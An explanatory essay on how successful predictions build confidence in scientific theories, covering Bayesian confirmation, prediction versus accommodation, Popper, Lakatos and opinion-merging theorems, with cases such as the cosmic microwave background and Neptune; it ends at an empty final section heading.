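# How predictive success builds confidence in a scientific theory, and where that reasoning fails

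## What does it mean to trust a theory by degrees?

In the philosophy of science, confirmation is the support that evidence gives to a theory, and it comes in degrees. An observation may make a theory slightly more believable or make it hard to doubt, but hardly any observation settles the matter on its own. Much of the literature on confirmation concerns how much support a theory gains when it correctly predicts a result, and whether it gains as much when scientists already knew the result and shaped the theory to fit it.

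Cosmology has a well-known case of each. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman, who worked with the physicist George Gamow, predicted that if the universe began hot and dense, light from its early history should still fill space. The young universe would have been an opaque plasma, and light could travel freely only once the plasma had cooled enough for electrons and nuclei to join into atoms. Alpher and Herman estimated that the expansion of space had since cooled this light to about 5 kelvin, five degrees above absolute zero. Few astronomers took the prediction seriously (Ćirković and Perović 2017, *Alternative Explanations of the Cosmic Microwave Background*). In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave signal coming equally from all directions. They had not been looking for it and at first blamed their equipment.

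The main rival to the hot big bang was the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter appears as space expands, keeping the density constant. According to *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (2012), a historical review, the classical version of that theory had no natural explanation for the signal. In the mid-1970s Fred Hoyle, one of its founders, and two colleagues proposed that grains in interstellar space absorb starlight and re-emit it at long wavelengths. The grains were first graphite needles and later slender iron "whiskers", which seemed likely to work better. With the right grains, the radiation no longer counted against an eternal universe, but Hoyle and his colleagues had chosen the grains for that purpose.

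Most people's instinct is that the cosmic microwave background supports the hot big bang more than it supports an eternal universe with whiskers in it, but the history is messier than that suggests. Gamow's group repeatedly revised its estimate of the radiation's temperature, with values ranging from 5 to 50 kelvin. Calculations in the early 1960s gave about 40, and physicists cut that figure roughly tenfold after the radiation was discovered in 1965. So the theory predicted that the radiation would exist, be even across the sky, and have the spectrum of a body at a single temperature between a few and a few dozen kelvin, but physicists had to measure the exact temperature. The argument also continued after the discovery. Ćirković and Perović show that the standard interpretation gained ground over some three decades, and that serious alternatives remained until the COBE satellite's measurements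 in the 1990s.

### The terms

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The *prior* is the credence in a theory before a given piece of evidence comes in, so a cosmologist who in 1964 gave the hot big bang a one in five chance had a prior of 0.2. The *posterior* is the credence after the evidence comes in. After hearing about the microwaves, the same cosmologist might have moved to 0.7.

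A *likelihood* is the probability that a theory gives to a piece of evidence. For example, the theory that a coin is fair gives three heads in a row a likelihood of one in eight. People often mistake this for the probability that the theory is true. Hearing creaks at night doesn't make it nearly certain that a ghost lives upstairs, even if a ghost would almost certainly cause them.

Here, a *prediction* is a consequence of a theory that someone derived without using the result it foretells. The result may already be known. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer Andrew McKellar studied how cyanogen molecules in space absorb starlight and used this to estimate a "temperature of deep space" of about 2.3 kelvin. He had detected the background radiation indirectly without knowing it. Alpher and Herman did not use his number, so their 1948 forecast still counts as a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia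 of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that earlier philosophers used the word more strictly, for consequences that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed. The stricter use makes a theory's support depend on when somebody happened to learn a fact, which many later writers found implausible.

*Accommodation* is fitting a theory to results that went into building it, as Hoyle and his colleagues did with the whiskers. A *retrodiction* is a prediction about the past, checked against evidence not yet seen. For example, a geologist who thinks a glacier once filled a valley can predict that the bedrock will have scratches on it, and then dig. An *auxiliary assumption* is an additional assumption that a theory needs before it yields any prediction. Alpher and Herman needed a value for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers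 in the 1940s knew it poorly, which is one reason the forecasts varied.

### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior. In words: take the credence in the theory before the evidence, multiply it by the probability the theory gives to the evidence, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall. With T for the theory and E for the evidence,

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}$$

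where the vertical bar means "given". The overall probability of the evidence has two parts, because E can turn up with T true or with T false:

$$P(E) = P(E \mid T)\,P(T) + P(E \mid \text{not-}T)\,P(\text{not-}T)$$

The cosmologist from the earlier example has a prior of 0.2 in the hot big bang, and E is the discovery of a faint, even microwave glow. Suppose the probability of finding the glow is 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. (All these numbers are invented.) The first probability is below 1 because the auxiliary assumptions could be wrong or the antenna too crude. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the bottom is 0.18 + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.26. The posterior is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69.

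Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the theory is true in 200, and the glow appears in 180 of those. The theory is false in the other 800, and the glow appears in 80 of those. An observer who sees the glow is therefore in one of 260 situations, and the theory is true in 180 of them.

The result depends most on the 0.1. If the other cosmologies had also led people to expect the glow, with a probability of 0.8, the same sum would give 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22. The theory would have predicted the glow just as successfully, but its probability would barely have risen. The 0.1 is also the hardest figure to estimate. A likelihood for T can often be calculated from T itself, but "not-T" covers every alternative, including ones that nobody has written down. When further evidence arrives, the posterior becomes the new prior and the calculation starts again.

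### Why a correct prediction is not a proof

Even if the theory implies that the glow exists, finding the glow does not prove the theory true. Logicians call inferring the theory from the glow affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, rain overnight would make the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a water main may have burst.

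Ancient astronomers described the sun, moon and planets as moving around the earth on circles mounted on other circles, called epicycles. This theory was wrong about the structure of the heavens, but as William Whewell pointed out in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, it predicted eclipses correctly and yielded usable tables of where the planets would be.

What the invalid argument gets right is the direction. Suppose the theory strictly implies the result, so that P(E | T) is 1. Bayes' rule then shrinks to

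$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(T)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing by a number smaller than 1 makes a quantity bigger, so learning E raises the credence in T as long as E was not already certain and T had some credence to begin with. On the usual Bayesian definition, E then supports T, because P(T | E) is greater than P(T). The credence reaches 1 only if E could not have happened if T were false, and scientists can almost never say that.

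A failed prediction rarely proves a theory false. The argument "if T then E; not E; therefore not T" is valid, but E usually follows only from T together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. A scientist may then reject the theory for a rival, revise it, or keep it and change an auxiliary assumption, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes. When physicists who had calculated a sky temperature of 40 kelvin learned that the sky was much colder, they kept the hot big bang theory and corrected the number.

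### Whewell, Mill and Popper

The modern argument about what prediction is worth began in Victorian England. Whewell, a Cambridge polymath who wrote on the history and philosophy of science, held that a hypothesis should predict things nobody has observed as well as explain what people have. Those things could lie in the past or the future, since a general rule covers both. When such predictions prove correct, he wrote, the agreement "cannot be the work of chance".

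Whewell made a weaker claim and a stronger one, which later summaries tend to confuse. The weaker claim was that if a hypothesis predicts more facts of the kind it was made to explain, there is "some large portion of truth" in its principles. He could say this even of epicycles. He reserved certainty for *consilience*, where a hypothesis made for one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton's theory of gravitation, for instance, also explained the slow wobble of the earth's axis. Whewell said he knew of no case in which a theory with this kind of success had later proved false. He also thought that false theories become recognizable as they grow, because their defenders have to keep adding unrelated parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes his example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.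 To reconcile it with the measured weights of bodies, its defenders had to suppose that it had negative weight.

John Stuart Mill rejected this view. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he wrote that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he found it strange that scientific thinkers relied on them. Physicists of the day explained light as waves in an elastic fluid, the ether, and their theory had correctly predicted that two beams could meet and produce darkness. Mill argued that if light already behaves like waves in a fluid in many ways, it is no surprise that it does so in one more. In his view, the match shows that light and fluid waves obey some of the same laws, but leaves open whether the fluid exists.

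Whewell answered with an analogy. If someone copies a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered and correctly guesses those letters, he argued, that person must surely have worked out what the inscription means. Mill replied that the long visible part was what already made the reading convincing. A wrong reading that fitted every visible letter would probably fit the last few as well.

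In terms of Bayes' rule, Whewell and Mill disagreed largely about the probability of the predicted fact if the theory is false. Whewell took it to be close to zero; he said a correct prediction would be "quite unaccountable" on a false theory. Mill thought it could be high for any theory that had already fitted a large body of facts. How far apart they were also depends on what T stands for. Mill agreed that chance could not explain the fit if T is "light follows the laws of waves", so they differed little about that claim. But Mill had the stronger case if T is "space contains an elastic fluid", because a theory can have the right equations and still be wrong about what the world is made of. Whewell came close to granting this when he judged the theory of epicycles true "to a great extent" but false about the structure of the heavens. Neither man had a way to estimate how many wrong theories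 would have passed the same test. Their disagreement survives in the debate over *predictivism*, the view that evidence supports a theory more when predicted than when accommodated.

A century later, the philosopher Karl Popper valued risky predictions as highly as Whewell had but concluded much less from their success. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he described how a scientist tests a new theory by combining it with statements already accepted and deducing predictions. The scientist selects predictions that do not follow from the current theory, and above all those that contradict it. If a prediction fails, that counts against the new theory. If it succeeds, the theory has "proved its mettle" for now, and Popper called such a theory corroborated. He denied that this success could establish the theory as true, or "even as merely 'probable'".

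Popper argued that we should ask which tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of how probable it is, because he thought that trying to justify such a probability from experience leads to a regress. To get from observed cases to a probability for a general law, we need a principle saying that observed cases are a guide to unobserved ones. That principle is itself a general claim about the world. If we use experience to support it, we need a further principle to justify that step, and so on without end. If we don't, we have to accept it without evidence.

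Bayes' rule does not answer this objection. It specifies how evidence should change a person's credence but not what credence to start with, and someone whose prior in a law is exactly zero will stay at zero however many of its predictions succeed. But Popper also wanted scientists to tentatively accept the theories that survive testing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that he could never reconcile this advice with his rejection of induction. An engineer choosing which of two theories to use for a bridge wants to know how each will do on loads that nobody has tried. If surviving past tests makes a theory no more probable, it is hard to see why the engineer should prefer the theory that survived.

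## How do confirmed predictions shift confidence away from rival explanations?

Comparing the probabilities of two theories is easier than calculating the probability of either one alone. Calculating a single theory's probability with Bayes' rule requires the overall probability of the evidence, which depends on every alternative theory, including those nobody has thought of. That quantity cancels in the ratio of the two theories' probabilities.

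### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Write the rule once for a theory A and once for its rival B:

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E)} \qquad P(B \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(E)}$$

Both fractions have P(E) at the bottom, so dividing the first equation by the second removes it:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The fraction on the left is the *posterior odds*, how many times more credible A is than B after the evidence. The last fraction is the *prior odds*, the same comparison before the evidence. The middle fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) points out that the evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. If two scientists agree on how probable each theory makes a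 result, any disagreement about the final odds must come from different prior odds.

Suppose A is a new theory with a credence of 0.10, B is an established one with a credence of 0.90, and one of them is true. The odds on A start at 1:9. Suppose also that scientists derive a series of predictions from A, and each predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. Each success then multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The odds rise to 1:3 after one success, 1:1 after two, and 27:1 after five. Odds of *a*:*b* are equivalent to a credence of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so after five successes the credence in A is 27/28, or about 0.96.

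The sixth prediction has a 0.1 probability of failing under A and a 0.7 probability under B. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/7, and the odds fall to 27:7, or about 4:1.

| Results so far | Odds, A : B | Credence in A | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | |
| 1 success | 1 : 3 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 2 successes | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 3 successes | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
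| 4 successes | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 5 successes | 27 : 1 | 0.964 | +0.064 |
| 5 successes, then a sixth | 81 : 1 | 0.988 | +0.024 |
| 5 successes, then a failure | 27 : 7 | 0.794 | −0.170 |

For any number of tests, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the product of the likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(B \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid B)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(E_n \mid A)}{P(E_n \mid B)}$$

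Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the tests are independent given each theory. If A is true, learning the first result must not change the probability of the second, and the same must hold if B is true. The results need not be independent for someone who doesn't know which theory is true. For that person, the probability of a success starts at (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.36 and rises to 0.45 after one success, because A has become more credible.

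The assumption fails when the tests share a source of error, such as a badly calibrated instrument. In the extreme case, a second "test" that only rereads the first photographic plate has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating a cluster of linked results as one large test with a single likelihood under each theory.

The same entry has an example in which the evidence is mixed. A coin comes up heads 72 times in 100 tosses. Under the two hypotheses, the coin is either fair or bent to land heads three times in four. Each head multiplies the odds on the bent coin by 1.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.5), and each tail halves them. Together, the 72 heads and 28 tails favor the bent coin by nearly 18,000 to 1. Someone who initially thought a fair coin 100 times more plausible should end up thinking the bent one about 180 times more plausible, even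 though 28 of the tosses counted against it.

The odds between two theories determine the credence in each only if there are no other possibilities. If A and B could both be false, odds of 27:1 still show how A compares with B, but the credence in A must be lower than 0.964. Philosophers call the possibility that every theory on the list is false the *catch-all*. When somebody formulates a new rival, part of the catch-all's prior probability moves to it, and evidence then changes its credence by the same rules as for the other theories. If a rival gives every result the same probability as A does, no result can shift confidence from that rival to A.

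### Why the gain flattens

Each success triples the odds on A, but the credence in A can't go above 1, so the gains in credence eventually shrink. The third success adds 0.25 and the sixth adds only 0.024. The sixth still triples the odds, as the third does, and it cuts the probability that A is false from 1 in 28 to 1 in 82.

The gain also shrinks because successes become less surprising. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in A by 0.9 divided by the overall probability of a success. Before the first test that probability is 0.36, so the first success multiplies the credence by 2.5. By the sixth test it is 0.88, and a success multiplies the credence by only 1.02. A different kind of test would then be more informative. A single result with a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.01 under B would multiply the odds by 90, more than four ordinary successes combined.

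### Why risky predictions count for more

Suppose an experiment measures a quantity on a scale from 0 to 100, and every value is equally likely under B. If A gives a probability of 0.9 to a value between 20 and 80, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Starting from odds of 1:9, the credence in A rises from 0.10 to 0.14. If A instead gives a probability of 0.9 to a value between 49 and 51, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45, and the credence rises to 0.83. A failed prediction also lowers the odds on A more when the range is narrow, dividing them by almost 10 rather than by 4.

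Popper wrote in 1963 that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that, "unenlightened by the theory in question", we would have expected a result that contradicted the theory. In the terms used here, the result must be improbable if the theory is false. The odds form makes this a matter of degree. Popper would have given no weight to a success that was fairly likely anyway, but it still moves the odds by a factor of 1.5.

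The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Popper came to this view as a young man thinking about Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis. He thought their supporters could explain anything that happened, which he considered a weakness. Probability theory shows why it is one. The probabilities a theory gives to the possible outcomes of an experiment must add up to 1, so if there are ten outcomes and the theory fits them all equally well, it gives each a probability of 0.1. A supporter who says afterward that the theory made the outcome certain, and who would have said so about any of the ten, has in effect assigned probabilities that add up to 10.

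A precise prediction supports a theory only if the theory makes that precise result probable. Early forecasts from the hot big bang theory left the temperature of the cosmic background radiation very uncertain. If a physicist had guessed the correct 2.7 kelvin without deriving it from the theory, the prediction would have been very risky, but its success would have been luck and added little to the case for the theory.

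### The next prediction and the universal law

Confidence in a theory is different from confidence in its next prediction, though the two are easy to confuse. Before any tests, the credence in A is only 0.10, but its first prediction has a 0.36 chance of coming true because the result often occurs under B as well. After five successes, the credence in A is 0.96 and its next prediction has a 0.88 chance of coming true. The difference can be much larger when the theory is a universal law, which covers every case there will ever be.

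The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a well-known version of this problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance *p*, and that the trials are independent once *p* is fixed. Laplace assumed a *uniform prior* over *p*, which spreads credence evenly between 0 and 1, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. Averaged over all these values, the probability of *n* successes in a row is

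$$\int_0^1 p^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

To find the probability of *m* further successes after *n* in a row, divide the probability of *n* + *m* in a row by the probability of *n* in a row:

$$P(m \text{ more successes} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For *m* = 1 this is Laplace's *rule of succession*, whose general form for *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 101/102, or about 99%. But the probability that the next 1,000 trials all succeed is 101/1101, or about 9%, and the probability that an endless run of trials all succeed is zero.

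These answers are consistent, because 100 successes are good evidence that *p* is high but poor evidence that it is exactly 1. If *p* were 0.995, 100 trials would all succeed about 61% of the time, and 1,000 trials would all succeed less than 1% of the time.

Critics object most to the credence of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains its origin with a coin of unknown bias. Under a uniform prior, the credence that the bias lies in some interval equals the interval's length. A single exact value has length 0, so the claims that the coin is exactly fair and that it always lands heads both start with a credence of 0, which no evidence can raise. Some philosophers consider this prior irrational because they think any claim that could be true deserves a credence above 0. Others see nothing incoherent in it.

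Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, thought scientists plainly come to believe general laws, and proposed setting aside part of the prior for the law. Suppose we give a credence of 0.10 to "every trial succeeds" and spread the other 0.90 evenly over *p*, as Laplace did. 100 straight successes have a probability of 1 under the law and 1/101 under the uniform part, so they raise the odds on the law from 1:9 to 101:9. The credence in the law is now 0.92, and the probability of another 1,000 straight successes is about 93%, compared with 9% under Laplace's prior on the same evidence.

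A uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on which quantity is treated as uniform. Spreading credence evenly over *p* gives a credence of 0.5 to *p* being below 0.5, while spreading it evenly over *p*² gives the same claim only 0.25. Ignorance alone is no reason to choose one quantity over the other.

Another objection is that the rule leaves out everything we know about how the trials work. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of recorded history and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident.

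### Do people with different priors end up agreeing?

Laplace and Jeffreys draw very different conclusions from the same 100 successes, which raises the worry that such conclusions depend on personal taste. Bayesians usually reply that enough evidence overwhelms the priors. Suppose A is true and 20 tests produce the expected 18 successes and 2 failures. The likelihood ratios multiply to about 7.9 million in favor of A. Someone who gave A a prior of 0.10 is now almost certain of it, and someone who gave it one chance in a million now has a credence of 0.89. Another 20 tests with the same results would make the second person almost certain too.

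The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people must see the same evidence, which keeps accumulating and would eventually settle every question they have opinions about. The first person must also give zero probability to every event that the second gives zero probability, a condition called *absolute continuity*. The first person then assigns probability 1 to their opinions *merging*, which means that their largest disagreement about any event, however complicated, shrinks toward zero. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, both people assign probability 1 to merging.

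Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors meet this condition in only one direction. Laplace's prior gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under Jeffreys's mixed prior, so a follower of Laplace is sure that their opinions will merge. That person expects a trial to fail sooner or later, and a single failure would refute the law and leave the two with identical opinions. But a follower of Jeffreys gives a probability of 0.10 to a world in which no trial ever fails. In that world, the follower of Jeffreys becomes ever more certain of the law, while the follower of Laplace keeps giving it a credence of 0. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), absolute continuity is essentially a necessary condition for merging.

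Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a related theorem for hypotheses stated in a formal language that contains arithmetic and terms for what we observe. If every two possible worlds differ in the result of at least one test, credence in a true hypothesis tends toward 1 and credence in a false one tends toward 0, except in a set of worlds whose total probability is zero. Two people whose priors rule out the same things will also come to agree. Gaifman and Snir called a credence of 0 in a consistent claim a kind of dogmatism, because no evidence can change it.

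Neither theorem specifies how long agreement takes. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, one gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. Their largest disagreement on any question is still 23 percentage points, down from 99, because they don't yet fully agree about the coin's bias. So people can agree about the next case long before they agree about the process that produces it. The lecture also notes that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because both people spread their credence over a continuous range of biases and so gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. A different theorem explains why they converge.

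The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem about likelihood ratios that limits how long evidence is likely to take to favor a true theory over a false rival. In the simplest case, each experiment could produce a result that the false theory rules out. If the true theory gives such a result a probability of at least 0.10 each time, the probability of at least one refutation in 19 experiments is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. The theorem doesn't depend on anyone's priors, but it requires the two theories to disagree about some possible results and people to agree about the likelihoods.

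When people disagree about the likelihoods, the same evidence can drive them further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two experts forecasting an election with two candidates from each party. Both experts learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the first party nominated its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one. The second expert thinks both parties nominated their stronger candidates, and that the first party's is the strongest of all four. The first expert's credence that the first party will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and the second expert's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for one person and above 1 for the other. Scientists can avoid this by working out what each theory implies for an experiment before anyone sees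 the result.

A deeper objection is that the probability in "with probability 1" comes from the person's own prior. The theorems therefore show that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. Gaifman and Snir accepted this and called their result an "inner justification" that could not justify any particular prior.

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argued that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. For any Bayesian agent, infinitely many data sequences would prevent convergence to the truth, and if the agent is open-minded in a certain sense, the typical sequence would do so. Yet the theorems require the agent to be certain that it will converge, which Belot regarded as a kind of arrogance.

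Elga (2015) replied in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians can avoid this by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the credence that some possibility in an infinite list of mutually exclusive ones is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Some Bayesians had already rejected the rule because of a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, where each ticket seems to deserve a credence of 0 even though some ticket is certain to win. Giving up the rule allows Bayesians to be humble, but they lose the guarantee that made the theorems attractive.

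*Pride and Probability*, a later article on this dispute, describes the results as showing what Bayesian agents expect of their own future credences. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proved a version about forecasters' track records. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either their forecasts converge, though both may still be wrong, or the data discredit at least one of them.

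### What a failed prediction does

In the A and B example, a failure after five successes cuts the odds on A by a factor of seven, but A remains more credible than B. The failure would have refuted A only if its probability under A had been zero, and it was 0.1. Much of that 0.1 usually comes from doubts about the auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't tell us whether to blame the theory or one of these assumptions. This is called *Duhem's problem* after the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who pointed it out in 1906. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later made the argument more broadly.

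When a prediction fails, probability can still help show whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is more likely to be wrong. Suppose A implies each predicted result as long as the telescope is correctly aligned. Each test uses a different telescope, and each telescope has a 0.9 chance of being aligned. If A is true, the prediction fails whenever the telescope is misaligned, so it has the same 0.9 chance of success as before. Under B, the prediction has a 0.3 chance of success whether or not the telescope is aligned.

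After five successes, a failure lowers the credence in A from 0.96 to 0.79 and the credence that this telescope was aligned from 0.90 to 0.19, so misalignment is the more likely explanation. If the first test had failed in the same way, the credence in A would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.016, and the credence that the telescope was aligned would have fallen only from 0.90 to 0.89. Scientists can therefore be right to keep a theory with a good record but abandon a new one after the same failure.

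Supporters of a successful theory could keep blaming the telescope whenever an observation contradicts the theory. Testing the auxiliary assumption separately can help prevent this, for example by pointing the telescope at a star whose position is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an auxiliary assumption in one experiment can be the hypothesis under test in another. If rival theories rely on different auxiliary assumptions, each experiment compares the theories together with those assumptions.

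Astronomers faced Duhem's problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory but dropped the assumption that all the large planets were known, and calculated where an unseen one would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, looked there and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. A planet placed at random along the zodiac would have been that close about once in 180 tries.

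Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it. In 1915 Einstein used his new theory of gravity, general relativity, to explain Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

### How Lakatos judged repairs

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, proposed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. He thought scientists work within *research programmes*, each with a *hard core* of claims that its supporters won't give up. When predictions fail, they change the auxiliary assumptions around the hard core, which he called the *protective belt*. For nineteenth-century astronomers, Newton's laws were part of the hard core and the list of planets was part of the protective belt.

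Lakatos accepted protecting the hard core in this way, but he judged each change by what it led to. A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts something unexpected, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions turn out to be correct. The first repair to Newtonian astronomy was progressive in both senses, while Vulcan was only theoretically progressive. Lakatos compared programmes over long periods and held that one defeats another by being more empirically progressive.

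The odds form explains much of this standard's appeal. An *ad hoc hypothesis*, one added to rescue a theory from a particular failure, removes the failure but usually makes the theory and hypothesis together less probable at the outset, because more things have to be true at once. A successful new prediction can more than offset that loss. Astronomers found Neptune where the repaired theory predicted, and almost nobody would have expected a planet there otherwise.

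According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked in Lakatos's tradition, distinguished three ways in which a repair to a theory can be ad hoc. It may have no new testable consequences. It may have new consequences, none of them confirmed. Or it may fit badly with the programme's guiding ideas, even if its predictions succeed. The Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc in the second way, and so was the Neptune hypothesis until Galle observed the planet.

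A repair can therefore stop being ad hoc when new evidence comes in, though this may take a long time. In 1930 physicists could not explain why some energy seemed to vanish in a type of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, now known as the neutrino, was carrying it away. Some philosophers have discussed his proposal as a classic ad hoc rescue, and Pauli worried that nobody would ever detect the particle. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. Lakatos's standard explains why that detection mattered so much, but it doesn't specify how long physicists should have been willing to wait for it.

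## Does a prediction count for more than an explanation of known facts?

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. One uses her theory to predict a result, runs the experiment and gets that result. Another runs the experiment first and then alters her theory to fit. The third secretly does what the second did, then publicly "predicts" the result she already has and runs the experiment again. This third scientist has clearly deceived people. But all three have a theory that fits the evidence, and if only the fit matters, she lied about something that has no bearing on whether her theory is true.

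Under Bayes' rule, only the fit between theory and evidence seems to matter. The likelihood P(E | T) depends on what the theory T implies about the evidence E, and it is the same whether or not the theorist had seen E. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, adds two awkward consequences of counting predictions for more. If Einstein had known that the sun bends starlight and had used that fact to build general relativity, we would have to trust the same equations less. A scientist who used all the available evidence would also end up with a worse-supported theory than one who hadn't looked at it.

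Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, showed that the argument from Bayes' rule is too quick. We usually know more than T and E. We also know how somebody came to propose T, and that can be evidence too. Let O be the claim that the theorist had E to work with. Predictivism then says

$$P(T \mid E, \text{not-}O) > P(T \mid E, O)$$

and nothing in probability theory rules this out. Nothing in probability theory makes it true either, so predictivists have to explain why O should bear on T at all.

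### Prediction as a virtue and as a symptom

*Strong predictivism* holds that predicting a fact counts for more in itself than explaining a known one. Even someone who knew everything else about a theory and its evidence would still need to ask whether the theorist had used that evidence to build the theory. *Weak predictivism* holds that prediction is a sign of something else that matters, much as a long line outside a restaurant is a sign of good food. Someone who can judge that other thing directly doesn't need to know whether the evidence was predicted, just as someone who has eaten at the restaurant can ignore the line. Most predictivists today hold some version of the weak view, but they disagree about what prediction is a sign of.

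Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that the strong view gives mysterious importance to how a hypothesis originated, which no current theory of justification would explain. Roger White is one of the few who defend the strong view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits a result she didn't design it to fit, that suggests she aims reliably at the truth. If she did design it to fit, the design already explains the fit. White thinks this matters even to fully informed scientists, because they can't see exactly how reliable their own instruments and standards of evidence are. He may be right, but his argument treats prediction as a sign of reliability, which sounds a lot like the weak view applied to people who can never learn everything.

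A few philosophers have gone further and denied that a theory gets any support from evidence used to build it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with a counterexample. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, replacing each one, and 620 are black. We then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we used them to build it.

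Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found an ambiguity in Giere's argument. Saying that a hypothesis was bound to fit the data can mean that it would have fit whatever the data were, or that it would have fit even if it were false. Suppose someone averages the test scores from one class and proposes that the class's average score is that number. A hypothesis made this way will fit whatever the scores are, but a false claim about the average would not have matched them. Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis *severe* if the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false. By that standard, the claim about the class has passed about as severe a test as possible, even though it came straight from the data.

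She contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. Suppose researchers make 100 independent comparisons, none of the links is real, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A researcher who picks out such a link and builds a hypothesis around it has not tested the hypothesis severely, because the search would probably have produced a significant result even if every such hypothesis were false.

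Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses two standards. She judges the class average by whether that particular hypothesis could have fitted the data if it were false, and the infant study by how often the search produces *some* hypothesis that fits. Mayo replied that both standards belong to a single idea of severity. Even if she is wrong, the examples make it hard to maintain that using data to form a hypothesis always weakens the support the data give it.

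### Ninety-nine coin tosses

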